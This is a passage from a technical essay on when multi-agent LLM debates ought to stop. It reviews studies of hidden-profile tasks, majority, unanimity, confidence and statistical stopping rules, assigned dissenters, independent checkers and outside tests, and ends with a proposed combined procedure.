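Agents can also be wrong together because they have all seen the same part of the evidence. Psychologists call a task a hidden profile if the facts everyone has favour a wrong option and the facts that would correct it are scattered among the group members. An example is the evacuation task from Li and colleagues, with its bridge, tunnel and hill.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had groups of four students choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each. When every student read all the information, 83 percent of the groups chose A. In other groups, each student read only two of A's good points but all four of A's bad ones. Between them, the four students still had all eight good points, and the researchers warned them that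 members might have different information. Only 18 percent of these groups chose A.

Discussion mostly strengthened the students' existing preferences. In one version of the experiment, where the shared facts favoured candidate B, support for B rose from 61 percent of students before discussion to 75 percent after it, while support for A fell from 25 to 20 percent. All seven groups that chose A despite the scattered facts already had at least two members who preferred A.

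Stasser and Titus attribute this to how facts enter a discussion. People tend to mention facts that support their current preference, and a fact that more people know has more chances to come up. If each member of a group of four has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76 percent of the time, and a fact known to only one comes up 30 percent. In a group of seven, the first figure rises to 92 percent and the second stays at 30. A 2012 meta-analysis, summarised in *Consilience*, found that groups in such studies spend substantially more time on what everyone already knows.

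LLM groups have the same difficulty. Results on HiddenBench, the full set of 65 tasks from Li and colleagues, also differ widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 67.1 percent in groups, 31 points below its score with full information. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower in groups than with full information. Larger groups generally did worse. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three GPT-4.1 agents and by less than 1 point in groups of seven, though the larger groups were tested on only five tasks.

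More discussion did not reliably improve accuracy. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right 10.8 percent of the time after five rounds, 23.3 percent after 15 and 13.3 percent after 20. Before any discussion, individual agents were right less than 1 percent of the time. On tasks like these, early unanimous agreement on an answer is evidence against it, because every agent has seen the facts that favor a wrong answer.

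Li and colleagues then tested whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to use them, this time on 18 tasks:

| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Short structured exchange | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent posts all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Once the facts were shared, the agents used them well. Forcing each agent to post all its information is practical only if that information is short enough for the others to read. The structured exchange requires less sharing. For two rounds, each agent gives one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. It then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before it votes.

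These improvements may be smaller elsewhere. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55 percent in ordinary discussion across all 65 tasks, so the 18 tasks were probably harder than most. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved with all the facts and usually failed without them. The scores measure how badly a group can do when the decisive facts are scattered, but not how often that happens in ordinary work.

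## Stopping rules based on agreement or unchanged answers

In the evacuation task, all four agents could write "West City" in their first round. A rule that stops at unanimity would then end their work before any of them had mentioned the dam. This rule relies only on the agents' discussion, as do round limits, majority rules, rules that wait until answers stop changing, and thresholds on stated confidence. These rules are easy to build because they don't require a way to check an answer.

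### Six rules applied to one debate

An invented debate shows what each rule requires. Five agents answer a question whose correct answer is A, and each makes one model call per round. The last column gives the average probability the agents assign to B.

| Round | Answers | Confidence in B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, A, B, B, C | 0.42 |
| 2 | A, A, B, B, B | 0.61 |
| 3 | A, B, B, B, B | 0.80 |
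| 4 | B, B, B, B, B | 0.91 |
| 5 | B, B, B, B, B | 0.96 |
| 6 | B, B, B, B, B | 0.97 |

| Rule | Condition for stopping | Stops after round | Calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | More than 50% of agents give one answer | 2 | 10 |
| Supermajority | More than 66% give one answer | 3 | 15 |
| Fixed limit | Three rounds are over, and a vote picks the answer | 3 | 15 |
| Unanimity | All agents give one answer | 4 | 20 |
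| Confidence | Average confidence in one answer is at least 0.95 | 5 | 25 |
| No change | No agent changes its answer for two rounds | 6 | 30 |

Every rule returns B, the wrong answer. The slowest rule uses three times as many calls as the fastest without correcting the error, because the extra rounds give the minority more chances to switch but bring in no new evidence. A stricter rule would help if the agents in the minority could use the extra rounds to persuade the others, but Hao and colleagues found that a single correct agent seldom did so.

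### How often unanimous agents are wrong

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured the risk of stopping once all the models agree. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B answered 4,158 MMLU-Pro questions separately, then read one another's reasoning and answered again in three further rounds. They usually agreed within the first two rounds. When they agreed before the last round, they were right 94.9 percent of the time in mathematics but only 67.9 percent in law.

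By the end, the models agreed on 4,020 questions and were wrong on 586 of them. The error rate depended heavily on whether they had agreed from the start. (The figures for initial agreement follow from the published totals.)

| First answers | Questions | Unanimous and wrong at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the same | 2,195 | 117 (5.3%) |
| Different | 1,963 | 469 (23.9%) |

Agreement between separate first answers was therefore much better evidence of a correct answer than agreement reached through debate. Part of the gap must come from difficulty, since questions on which the models first disagree are probably harder. Wang and colleagues attribute wrong consensus to social reinforcement, but the control runs by Hao and colleagues suggest that some agents would have changed their answers anyway.

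### Voting and consensus compared

In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of ending a debate between three copies of Llama 3 8B with different expert personas. Under the consensus rules, agents worked towards one shared solution and said whether they agreed with the previous message. The debate stopped when more than 50 percent, more than 66 percent or all of them agreed, depending on the rule. Under the voting rules, agents kept several solutions open, discussed them for three rounds and then voted, with another round after a tie. No debate lasted more than five rounds.

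With three agents, the two lower consensus thresholds amount to the same rule, because two out of three is 66.7 percent. None of the three consensus rules did best throughout. The averages for each family, leaving out one voting rule that usually failed to produce a decision, were:

| Test | Voting | Consensus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA | 29.7 | 31.0 |
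| StrategyQA | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks. The case for voting is weaker than the table suggests. On MuSR, the small model had trouble following the prompt under the consensus rules, and the large gap did not appear with Llama 3 70B, which followed the prompt. On SQuAD 2.0, voting did better when the passage contained an answer, and consensus did better when it didn't. Voting groups also averaged 3.38 rounds of discussion, against 1.42 for consensus groups, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the decision rule from the effect of longer discussion.

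The omitted rule was approval voting, in which agents could vote for as many solutions as they liked. It produced no decision in 59 percent of cases, because the agents often approved every solution, which left a tie.

The steps before the decision affected accuracy at least as much as the decision rule did. By default, the first agent wrote a solution and the others tended to polish it, much as they might on a shared board. When every agent began by drafting its own solution, accuracy on StrategyQA rose by an average of 3.3 points. Letting agents see only one another's solutions, with no discussion, raised it by 7.4 points under the voting rules. By comparison, the best and worst of the seven rules were 5 points apart on that test.

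### Waiting until nothing changes

A no-change rule can end a debate without agreement. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) ends its simulated jury deliberations after three consecutive voting rounds in which no juror changes its vote. Those three rounds take 36 turns of argument. GPT-4o juries averaged between 44 and 64 turns in total, so the unchanged rounds took up more than half of a typical deliberation.

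*12 Angry AI Agents* treats a hung jury under this rule as an impasse, since the jurors have not run out of time. But an instruction to be open-minded tripled the rate at which Llama-4-Scout jurors changed their votes, though it had no effect on GPT-4o jurors. The size of the effect is uncertain because each condition had three runs. Still, an impasse that depends on one line of the prompt is poor evidence that the jurors have exhausted the arguments.

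Longer waiting periods are an expensive protection. Suppose a group has settled on a wrong answer, and in each round there is a probability q that some agent reopens the question. The chance that the group passes a test of k unchanged rounds is

(1 − q)^k

If q is 0.1, a group with the wrong answer passes a two-round test 81 percent of the time and a three-round test 73 percent of the time. It would pass even a ten-round test, which takes 50 calls with five agents, 35 percent of the time.

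For a shared draft, the equivalent is to stop when the text no longer changes in meaning. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested this on loops in which, for example, one agent writes and another criticises. The rule converts each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the distance between consecutive drafts u and v:

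distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The loop stops once the distance has stayed small for a set number of rounds and a separate quality score has stopped rising. A draft with a wrong date would pass the distance test if the critic improved only the style.

On HotpotQA, choosing the best round with hindsight scored 0.115 higher on the quality measure than every practical policy Shrivastava tried. The last draft was often not the best, so if a board deletes old drafts, agents can't return to a better one.

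Choosing the answer is a separate problem from choosing when to stop. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) describes a model trained to do both for debates between Llama 3.1 8B agents. The model averaged 57.3 percent over five tests. The average fell to 52.3 percent when the model decided only when to stop and a majority vote picked the answer.

### A statistical test for settled judgements

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, replace the simple no-change condition with a statistical test. Seven copies of a model act as judges, for example choosing the better of two responses, and debate for up to ten rounds. The test covers a whole set of questions at once:

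1. After each round, count how many of the seven judges are correct on each question.
2. Fit a probability distribution to these counts.
3. Compare it with the distribution from the previous round.
4. Stop when the two have been nearly identical for two rounds in a row.

#### The model of the counts

If every judge were independently right half the time, all seven would be right on only 0.8 percent of questions. Judges tend to succeed and fail together, so Hu and colleagues use a beta-binomial distribution, in which the judges' accuracy varies from question to question. Two parameters, α and β, determine how it varies. If both are 1, every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and all seven judges are right on 12.5 percent of questions. The probability that s of k judges are correct is

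BB(s; k, α, β) = C(k, s) × B(s + α, k − s + β) / B(α, β)

where C(k, s) is the number of ways to choose s judges from k, and B is the beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The full model mixes two of these distributions:

P(s) = w × BB(s; 7, α₁, β₁) + (1 − w) × BB(s; 7, α₂, β₂)

One part can describe questions the judges mostly get right, and the other can describe questions they mostly get wrong. The weight w is the first part's share of the mixture. A standard procedure called expectation-maximisation finds the five parameters. It estimates how likely each question is to belong to each part, refits both parts using those estimates, and repeats until the fit barely improves.

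#### The test

Let F_t(x) be the fitted probability that the judges' accuracy on a question is x or lower after round t. The test uses the largest gap between consecutive rounds, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D_t = the largest value of |F_t(x) − F_{t−1}(x)| over all x

If the model estimated an accuracy of one half or less for 40 percent of questions in one round and 33 percent in the next, D would be at least 0.07. The debates stop when D has been below 0.05 for two consecutive rounds, which guards against stopping at a temporary pause. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on JudgeAnything, a test of judging images and text, D fell below the threshold by round 3, rose again, and did not settle until round 6.

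#### Accuracy and savings

Across 22 combinations of model and test, the rule stopped the debates after two to eight rounds. The average was 5.1, about half of the full ten rounds, and accuracy was zero to 1.03 percentage points lower than after all ten. On JudgeBench, another test of judging responses, a stricter threshold of 0.01 never stopped the debates early, while 0.20 stopped them after four rounds.

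The rule saved no rounds compared with a fixed limit of three. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it used four to eight rounds and gained at most 0.6 points, well within sampling error. Hu and colleagues say the rule used fewer rounds, which their own figures contradict. A majority vote without debate also beat the ten-round debate in six of the 22 combinations. The largest gap was for Llama 3.1 8B on BIG-Bench, where the vote scored 81.8 percent and debate 74.0 percent.

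The rule counts correct judges, so it needs an answer key. It can't end a debate about a question whose answer nobody knows, but a designer could use it on a labelled sample to choose a round limit for similar questions. Pooling also hides changes on individual questions. If 50 questions went from seven correct judges to none while another 50 went from none to seven, the pooled counts wouldn't change and D would be zero.

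By round 2 on JudgeBench, the number of correct judges had clustered at zero and seven. The stopping test measures only stability, so it treats seven wrong judges the same as seven right ones. Without an answer key, the test would have to count votes for the leading answer, and it would record seven in both cases.

### Confidence and agreement scores

Under a confidence rule, the system averages the probabilities that the agents state for each answer and acts only if the highest average reaches a threshold. Wang and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.95 to the unanimous answers at the end of their debates. This threshold would have blocked 79.4 percent of the wrong answers and 26.8 percent of the right ones. By their counts, the system would have acted on about two thirds of the unanimous answers, including about 120 wrong ones. Its accuracy would have been 95.4 percent, compared with 85.4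 percent if it had accepted every unanimous answer.

They also tested conformal prediction, which uses labelled questions to set the threshold. It produces a list of candidate answers that should include the right one for at least 95 percent of questions. The system acts if the list has a single entry and otherwise asks a person. This method held back 81.9 percent of wrong unanimous answers and 31.9 percent of right ones, similar to the fixed threshold. In mathematics, it let through 31 of the 35 wrong unanimous answers. In law, it held back nearly everything, right or wrong.

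The 95 percent guarantee applies to a round chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover a system that stops at the first round with a single candidate. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) proposes a rule that limits the chance of acting on a wrong answer even when the stopping time varies. The rule stops the debate once a lower bound on reliability is high enough and otherwise defers to a person, but its guarantee depends on assumptions about reliability in similar debates.

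Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had a model score the agents' agreement from 0 to 1 after each round. The debaters were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.6 also did the scoring. A sequential test then added up the evidence:

Λ = sum over rounds of log(f₁(s) / f₀(s))

Here s is the agreement score, f₁ describes how often each score occurs in debates that end on a right answer, and f₀ does the same for wrong answers. With target error rates of 5 percent, the debate stops when Λ reaches 2.94 or −2.94, or after eight rounds.

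On GSM8K, the average score was 0.85 for right answers and 0.38 for wrong ones, and debates stopped after an average of 1.01 rounds. On MMLU, the averages were 0.93 for right answers and 0.95 for wrong ones, so the scores barely distinguished between them, and 99.5 percent of debates ran to the limit. However, Morandi fitted these distributions to only 40 questions per test. At the models' accuracy, only two or three of the MMLU debates and perhaps one of the GSM8K debates would have ended in a wrong answer.

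### What Hearsay-II did when progress stopped

Hearsay-II also monitored stagnation, but it first responded by widening the search. The run ended when no rival hypothesis was worth extending or the resources ran out. Even in the Feigenbaum run, where Erman and colleagues list stagnation as the trigger for the last step, the system had already tried to extend the surviving rivals.

In the invented debate, the no-change rule returns B after two rounds without a change. A system modelled on Hearsay-II would instead look for other answers at that point, for example by asking an agent that had not read the debate or by opening a source that no agent had cited. It would return B only if these attempts produced no serious rival or it ran out of resources.

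The difference partly reflects how much work each system has left. Hearsay-II had a long list of waiting tasks, so a lack of progress on the leading tasks was a reason to try others. A debate has no such list, and in another round the same agents mostly reread the same arguments. An LLM blackboard with unread files or untested claims is more like Hearsay-II, and stopping at the first sign of stability would leave that work undone.

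### When stopping early makes sense

Further rounds often add nothing, which is the main defence of these rules. Morandi compared three procedures on 200 questions from each test:

| Procedure | MMLU accuracy | Calls | GSM8K accuracy | Calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One vote, no debate | 94.4% | 3 | 99.0% | 3 |
| Five rounds of debate | 93.8% | 15 | 99.0% | 15 |
| Sequential test | 94.2% | 32 | 97.0% | 4 |

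None of the differences in accuracy is larger than sampling error, so the vote did as well as the debates while using a fifth as many calls. The models were already close to the maximum score, which left little for debate to improve.

More discussion can also do harm. When Kaesberg and colleagues varied the number of rounds before a vote from one to ten, accuracy on StrategyQA tended to fall slightly with more rounds, despite a jump at the tenth. In the same study, giving agents an extra chance to challenge the final answer made 3 percent of solutions worse on the reasoning tests and had no major effect on the knowledge tests. Raising the round limit in LbMAS did not reliably improve results either. Under the martingale argument, discussion alone is not expected to improve the agents' average belief.

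These results support stopping early rather than waiting for agreement. If discussion adds nothing, a single vote on separate first answers uses the least computation. Agreement is more useful for deciding which questions need further work. In the debates run by Wang and colleagues, the models agreed from the start on the answers to 2,195 questions, and about 5 percent of those answers were wrong. A system could have accepted those answers and worked further only on the other 1,963 questions.

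The defence of early stopping holds when the agents formed their first answers separately and already have all the evidence they could get. It fails when the facts are split among the agents, as in the hidden-profile tasks, because stopping early can leave decisive facts unshared. It also fails when agents read a shared draft before answering, since their first-round agreement may come from a single entry that none of them has checked.

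## Stopping rules that test the answer first

All six rules in the invented debate returned the wrong answer because none required anyone to check it. Five other rules require more than agreement, and each addresses a different cause of false consensus.

| Rule | Cause it addresses | Extra model calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private first answers | Conformity and cascades | None beyond an ordinary vote |
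| Retained runner-up | A false peak that crowds out its rivals | One or two per test |
| Assigned dissenter | Agreement before anyone looks for alternatives | One per challenge, plus replies |
| Independent checker | False notes on the board, and errors that one model repeats | One per check |
| Outside test | Any of these, including errors that all the models share | One to write the test |

### Private first answers

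Under this rule, every agent answers before it reads the board. The agents can't have copied each other at that point, so matching answers are better evidence than they would be after a discussion, as the debates run by Wang, Xie and colleagues showed.

An agent may also keep its disagreement to itself once discussion begins. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, measured this in nine models. In each round, every agent made a public recommendation. In a separate call, it gave a private answer after reading that nobody else would see it. Mansuri and colleagues used the two sets of answers to estimate three rates:

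- c, the withholding rate, is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- a, the internalisation rate, is how often an agent that does this also gives the majority's answer in private.
- γ, the net correction rate, is how much more often agents facing dissent switch from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

When almost everyone in a large group is wrong, the model multiplies the share of agents that are privately right by a fixed factor each round:

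Λ = 1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ

This share grows only if Λ is above 1, which requires c to be below a critical value:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, c* is about 0.55. With these values, the correct minority grows by 27 percent per round if agents withhold 30 percent of their dissent. If they withhold 70 percent, it shrinks by 17 percent per round, and the group settles on the wrong answer.

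On three of the four tasks, the gain from discussion over a simple vote shrank as c rose further above c*. The fourth, a set of multi-step questions called MuSiQue, showed no clear pattern. Its net correction rate was always negative, meaning that agents that reconsidered after seeing dissent got worse on average, so more openness would not have helped. The model also underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong start, because it omits the effect of new facts reaching the board.

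Mansuri and colleagues then fixed the withholding rate in four models. Making every agent state the majority's answer removed nearly all the benefit of discussion. Making every agent state its private answer increased the benefit only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models, which included Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public and in private. For models like these, a secret ballot has to come before the discussion. A ballot held afterwards would reveal little, because any influence has already changed the private answer.

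Mansuri and colleagues found that models that reasoned before answering voiced more of their dissent but also privately adopted the majority's answer more often. Switching their reasoning off made discussion more useful. Soffer and colleagues found that written reasoning halved conformity to a scripted wrong majority, and that with reasoning, larger models conformed less. These results seem to conflict, but the experiments measured different things. Soffer and colleagues counted wrong answers after a single exposure to a majority, while Mansuri and colleagues followed agents over several rounds in which each saw only part of the evidence.

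Reasoning models also tended to share evidence for their own answers and hold back the rest. A system that records an agent's private answer should therefore also request all relevant evidence from the agent at that point, including evidence against that answer.

Private first answers don't help when every agent starts with the same mistake, as all four could in the evacuation task. Their agreement would look convincing in the record but would not be evidence that the answer is right. The rule can also waste calls on tasks where no agent can give a sensible answer until others have done part of the work.

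### A runner-up that stays until evidence defeats it

Erman and colleagues explain that judging a hypothesis's credibility means evaluating all the plausible alternatives and how well the data support each. A group that has voted usually stops considering the losers. An LLM board has no upper limit like the one Hearsay-II's STOP used to drop rivals, but it can keep the second-placed answer after a vote until some evidence contradicts it.

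To apply the rule, the system looks for a fact that affects the two answers differently. If West City leads and North Hill is second, the obvious question is whether people can cross the bridge. That question gives the agents that know about the river and the dam a reason to mention them, which a general request for more discussion may not.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* (2026) describes a similar system, AgentAuditor, which arranges the agents' reasoning as a tree and compares the competing steps where branches diverge, instead of counting final answers. Across five multi-agent setups, its largest gains in accuracy were 5 percentage points over a majority vote and 3 points over a model acting as judge. Its developers also trained the model that does the comparing, using cases where the majority was wrong, so some of the improvement may come from that training.

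Further support comes from Wei and colleagues, who compared search methods using the board and agents of their programming system, ARIADNE. Greedy search, which never went back to a draft it had left, solved six fewer of the 165 problems than depth-first search and eight fewer than breadth-first search. ARIADNE's usual search did better than all three.

Each comparison takes one call to find a deciding question and often a second to answer it. The rule fails when the runner-up is also wrong, which is unavoidable if no agent has the right answer. When all the first answers match, there is also no runner-up to keep.

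### Assigned dissent

A system can create a rival by assigning one agent to disagree. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested such an agent on medical questions in *Silence is Not Consensus*. They call it the Catfish Agent, after the belief that a catfish keeps the sardines in its tank moving.

A moderator rates the difficulty of the case. For a case of medium difficulty, it recruits several experts, who answer separately and then discuss one another's answers. A dissenter watches for missed diagnoses and weak arguments, and challenges the group more forcefully the more readily it agrees. Once the experts agree, the discussion continues until two challenges in a row produce no real disagreement or the group reaches its round limit. The moderator then makes the final decision.

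In one example, the moderator first chose a CT scan for a woman who was 28 weeks pregnant and probably had a blood clot in her lung. The dissenter pointed out that the radiation could harm the fetus and suggested a different scan with a lower dose. The moderator switched to that scan, which was the right answer.

Wang, Yan and colleagues used GPT-4o to run five versions of the system on difficult questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark. "Silent" cases are medium-difficulty cases in which no expert responded during the discussion.

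| Version | Accuracy | Silent cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No dissenter | 36% | 21 of 34 |
| Dissenter advises the moderator only | 39% | 17 of 33 |
| Dissenter joins the experts only | 44% | 10 of 30 |
| Both, always in the same tone | 45% | 10 of 43 |
| Both, with adjusted tone | 50% | 6 of 35 |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 100 questions. At that size, the rise from 36 to 50 percent is barely larger than sampling error, and the differences between neighbouring versions are well within it. The dissenter also adds model calls, which might have raised the score even without dissent. AFlow, a method that automatically designs a sequence of prompts, scored 48 percent on the same questions with no assigned dissenter.

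Silence among the experts is a poor sign that their answer is wrong. In MedAgents, an earlier medical system, the experts were silent in 64 percent of all MedQA cases and in 61.9 percent of the cases the system got wrong. A dissenter that gets the experts talking therefore does not necessarily make them more accurate.

#### When dissent overturns a right answer

The accuracy figures combine the wrong answers that the dissenter corrected with the right ones it spoiled. The balance depends on how often the group was right to begin with:

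change in accuracy = f × (1 − p) − h × p

Here p is the group's accuracy before the challenge, f is the share of wrong answers that the challenge corrects, and h is the share of right answers that it overturns. If f is 30 percent and h is 10 percent, a group that starts at 36 percent accuracy gains 15.6 percentage points, while a group that starts at 90 percent loses 6. A group that starts at 75 percent neither gains nor loses.

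The MedQA questions came from a set chosen partly because models do badly on them, and GPT-4o alone answered only 32 percent correctly. The test therefore favoured dissent, since there were few right answers to overturn. On ordinary questions, the same dissenter could do more harm than good. Models can easily give in to a plausible argument, as GPT-4o did when Hao and colleagues had a scripted peer defend wrong answers. A dissenter should therefore have to name a claim that someone can check, and the answer should change only if the check supports that claim.

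Wang, Yan and colleagues describe a case of the opposite failure, in which the dissenter raised reasonable alternatives but the moderator kept its original, incorrect diagnosis.

The number of calls rises with the size of the group. If five experts reply to every challenge, the two failed challenges needed to end the discussion take 12 calls.

#### Real and assigned dissent in human groups

Experiments with people suggest that a real dissenter is better than an assigned one. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two such experiments. In the first, participants believed they were in groups of four, discussing by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. They were actually reading a script in which one member of the group argued for a much higher sum. All participants read the same arguments, but some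 believed the member was expressing a sincere opinion, while others believed the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate.

Participants who faced a real dissenter had more thoughts of their own afterwards and considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view.

The second experiment used a management problem and three kinds of devil's advocate, including one who was known to believe the position they argued. Even then, only the dissenter who had not been assigned the role led participants to propose more solutions and more creative ones. Neither experiment measured whether anyone reached a correct answer.

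Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) measured this in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. Groups of three chose a pilot from four candidates. Each person first read part of the information and privately recorded a preference, which the experimenters used to form the groups.

| Members' first choices | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the same, and wrong | 28 | 7% |
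| Different, but all wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Different, with one member right | 42 | 62% |
| Every member had all the information | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when nobody was right. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71 percent of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 percent for groups that agreed. But most groups in which everyone started out wrong still failed, so disagreement did not make up for the missing information.

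The evidence against devil's advocates is mixed. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews in which the technique improved group decisions, though they note that the improvement may come from the more structured discussion. None of these experiments tests whether LLM agents discount a dissenter they know is playing a role.

Among LLM agents, the closest equivalent to a real dissenter is an agent whose private first answer differed from the majority's. A system that has recorded those answers can ask that agent to argue for its answer, and assign an agent to dissent only if nobody disagreed. Nemeth describes a possible substitute for a real dissenter in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. After choosing a stock, one investment firm has someone spend several days writing about why the choice is wrong. A model could write a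 similar memo in one call, but it may have less effect because writing it takes no conviction.

### Checkers with a fresh context or a different model

An independent checker judges an answer without having taken part in the discussion. A copy of the same model with a fresh context hasn't read any false notes on the board, so it won't repeat them, but it still has the same misconceptions. A different model may not have those misconceptions, but it can still be misled if it reads the whole board. A checker should therefore get the question, the proposed answer and the original evidence, without the other agents' opinions.

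*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares what happens when models check their own solutions, those of related models, and those of other model families. Self-checking brought little benefit on any task, and checkers from another family were often more useful. Models tended to favour solutions that resembled their own reasoning, and further training in reasoning could worsen this bias.

What matters most is how many wrong answers the checker rejects. Suppose that a group is right 80 percent of the time and that the checker accepts 90 percent of its right answers. The accuracy of the accepted answers depends on how many wrong ones get through:

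| Wrong answers the checker accepts | Accuracy of accepted answers |
| --- | --- |
| 30% | 92.3% |
| 80% | 81.8% |

A checker that shares the group's errors resembles the second row. It adds less than 2 percentage points and still sends back a tenth of the right answers for further work. The checker's own accuracy can be misleading, because a checker that accepted everything would be correct 80 percent of the time and contribute nothing.

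Even a checker from another company may share the error, since Kim and colleagues found that accurate models tend to make the same mistakes. A single check is the least expensive way to catch a false note on the board because it takes one call, but it is less reliable when most models hold the same false belief.

### Outside tests

An outside test, such as running a program to see whether it crashes, can expose an error that every agent shares, because its result doesn't depend on a model's opinion. A proof checker does the same for mathematics written in a formal language, accepting a proof only if each step follows from the rules.

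ARIADNE combines a blackboard with this kind of feedback. It runs each draft program on a small set of tests, then runs the drafts that pass on a larger set, in an isolated environment where needed. The search continues until a program passes all the tests or the budget runs out, even if the other agents approve a draft sooner. If the budget runs out first, the system returns its highest-scoring draft.

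The feedback is less independent than it appears because a model writes many of the tests. The prompt calls for six to twelve tests, at least three of them with extreme inputs, and lets the model omit any expected output it is unsure of. A test without an expected output can reveal a crash or a slow program, but not a wrong answer. If the model misreads the problem and supplies an expected output based on that misreading, the test will reject correct programs and accept programs that make the same mistake.

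The score that guides the search weights correctness at 60 percent and speed and code quality at 20 percent each. The system also prompts a model to return a score after reading the test results, so the model's judgement may affect which draft the system develops next.

A misreading of the problem can affect every draft because all drafts use the same description of it. Wei and colleagues don't let agents change this description once the search begins, which keeps later errors out of it but makes an early error permanent. They acknowledge that a misreading could bias the tests and repairs, and plan to let the system revise its interpretation.

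Results from two real programming contests show why the official tests still matter. ARIADNE's first program passed them on 7 of 26 problems, and at least one of its first five passed on 14. So on seven problems, the system submitted a failing program before it found a correct one. The failing programs had not necessarily all passed ARIADNE's own tests, since some may have been the best available when the budget ran out.

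On the 165 CodeContests problems, ARIADNE with GPT-4o used about 30,400 tokens per problem, compared with 16,100 for CodeSim, an agent system with a more fixed sequence of steps. ARIADNE solved 77 problems and CodeSim solved 43, so ARIADNE used only 6 percent more tokens per solved problem. Most of the additional work went into repairs. On APPS, another set of programming problems, writing tests took about 1,400 tokens per problem and repairing programs took about 8,400.

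A wrong answer can also pass an outside test. A program may pass every test and still fail on an untested input, and a proof checker doesn't verify that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

### A combined procedure

The following procedure is a proposal. Researchers have tested versions of its parts, but none of the studies discussed above tested this combination.

```
ask each agent, alone, for an answer and all its evidence   # 1 call each
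post the evidence on the board
put the answers in order, most common first
leader = first answer
rival = second answer, if there is one

while calls remain:
    if there is no rival:
        if the leader has defeated a rival while leading:
            return leader
        rival = a dissenter's best alternative              # 1 call
    find a test on which leader and rival disagree          # 1 call
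    if the test can run outside the models:
        run it
    else:
        ask a different model, with a fresh context         # 1 call
    remove any answer that the result contradicts
    fill empty places from the remaining answers, in order
    if no answer remains: return "no answer"

return leader and rival as unresolved
```

When a test removes the leader, the rival takes its place. The new leader must then defeat a rival of its own before the procedure can return it. Otherwise, an answer could win just because the previous leader was wrong. If a test is inconclusive, both answers stay and the agents look for another test.

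Suppose five agents are trying to find out which of three recent changes, A, B or C, made a program crash. The cause is A alone. As in the invented debate, their first answers are A, A, B, B and C. A random tie-break between A and B makes B the leader.

| Step | Result | Calls | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private first answers | A, A, B, B, C | 5 | 5 |
| Undo change B and run the program | It still crashes, so B is out and A leads | 1 | 6 |
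| Undo change A and run the program | It works, so C is out | 1 | 7 |

The procedure returns A after seven calls, whereas the agreement rules took between 10 and 30 calls to return B. This comparison only illustrates how the steps fit together, because both cases are invented and this one has a quick and decisive test.

The procedure takes longer if all five agents first answer B. A dissenter suggests C, and undoing B shows that B is wrong. C now leads but has not defeated a rival, so the dissenter suggests A, and undoing C rules C out. A now needs a rival for the same reason, so the dissenter suggests a faulty machine. Undoing A stops the crash, which rules out the machine. The total is 11 calls: five first answers, three suggestions and three tests.

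Without a way to run the program, each test would need a call to a checker. If the checker also identified B as the cause, it would reject C at the first test. The procedure would return B after eight calls, and B would look better supported than it did after the first vote.

The additional steps may not improve answers enough to justify the extra model calls, even when they work as intended. *DeliberationBench* (Kaushal, 2025) compared several ways for LLMs to deliberate and reported findings that challenge the assumption that more complexity improves quality. A fair trial of the combined procedure would compare it with a simple vote that uses the same number of calls, and count both the right answers the procedure overturned and the wrong ones it corrected.

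### Questions with no outside test

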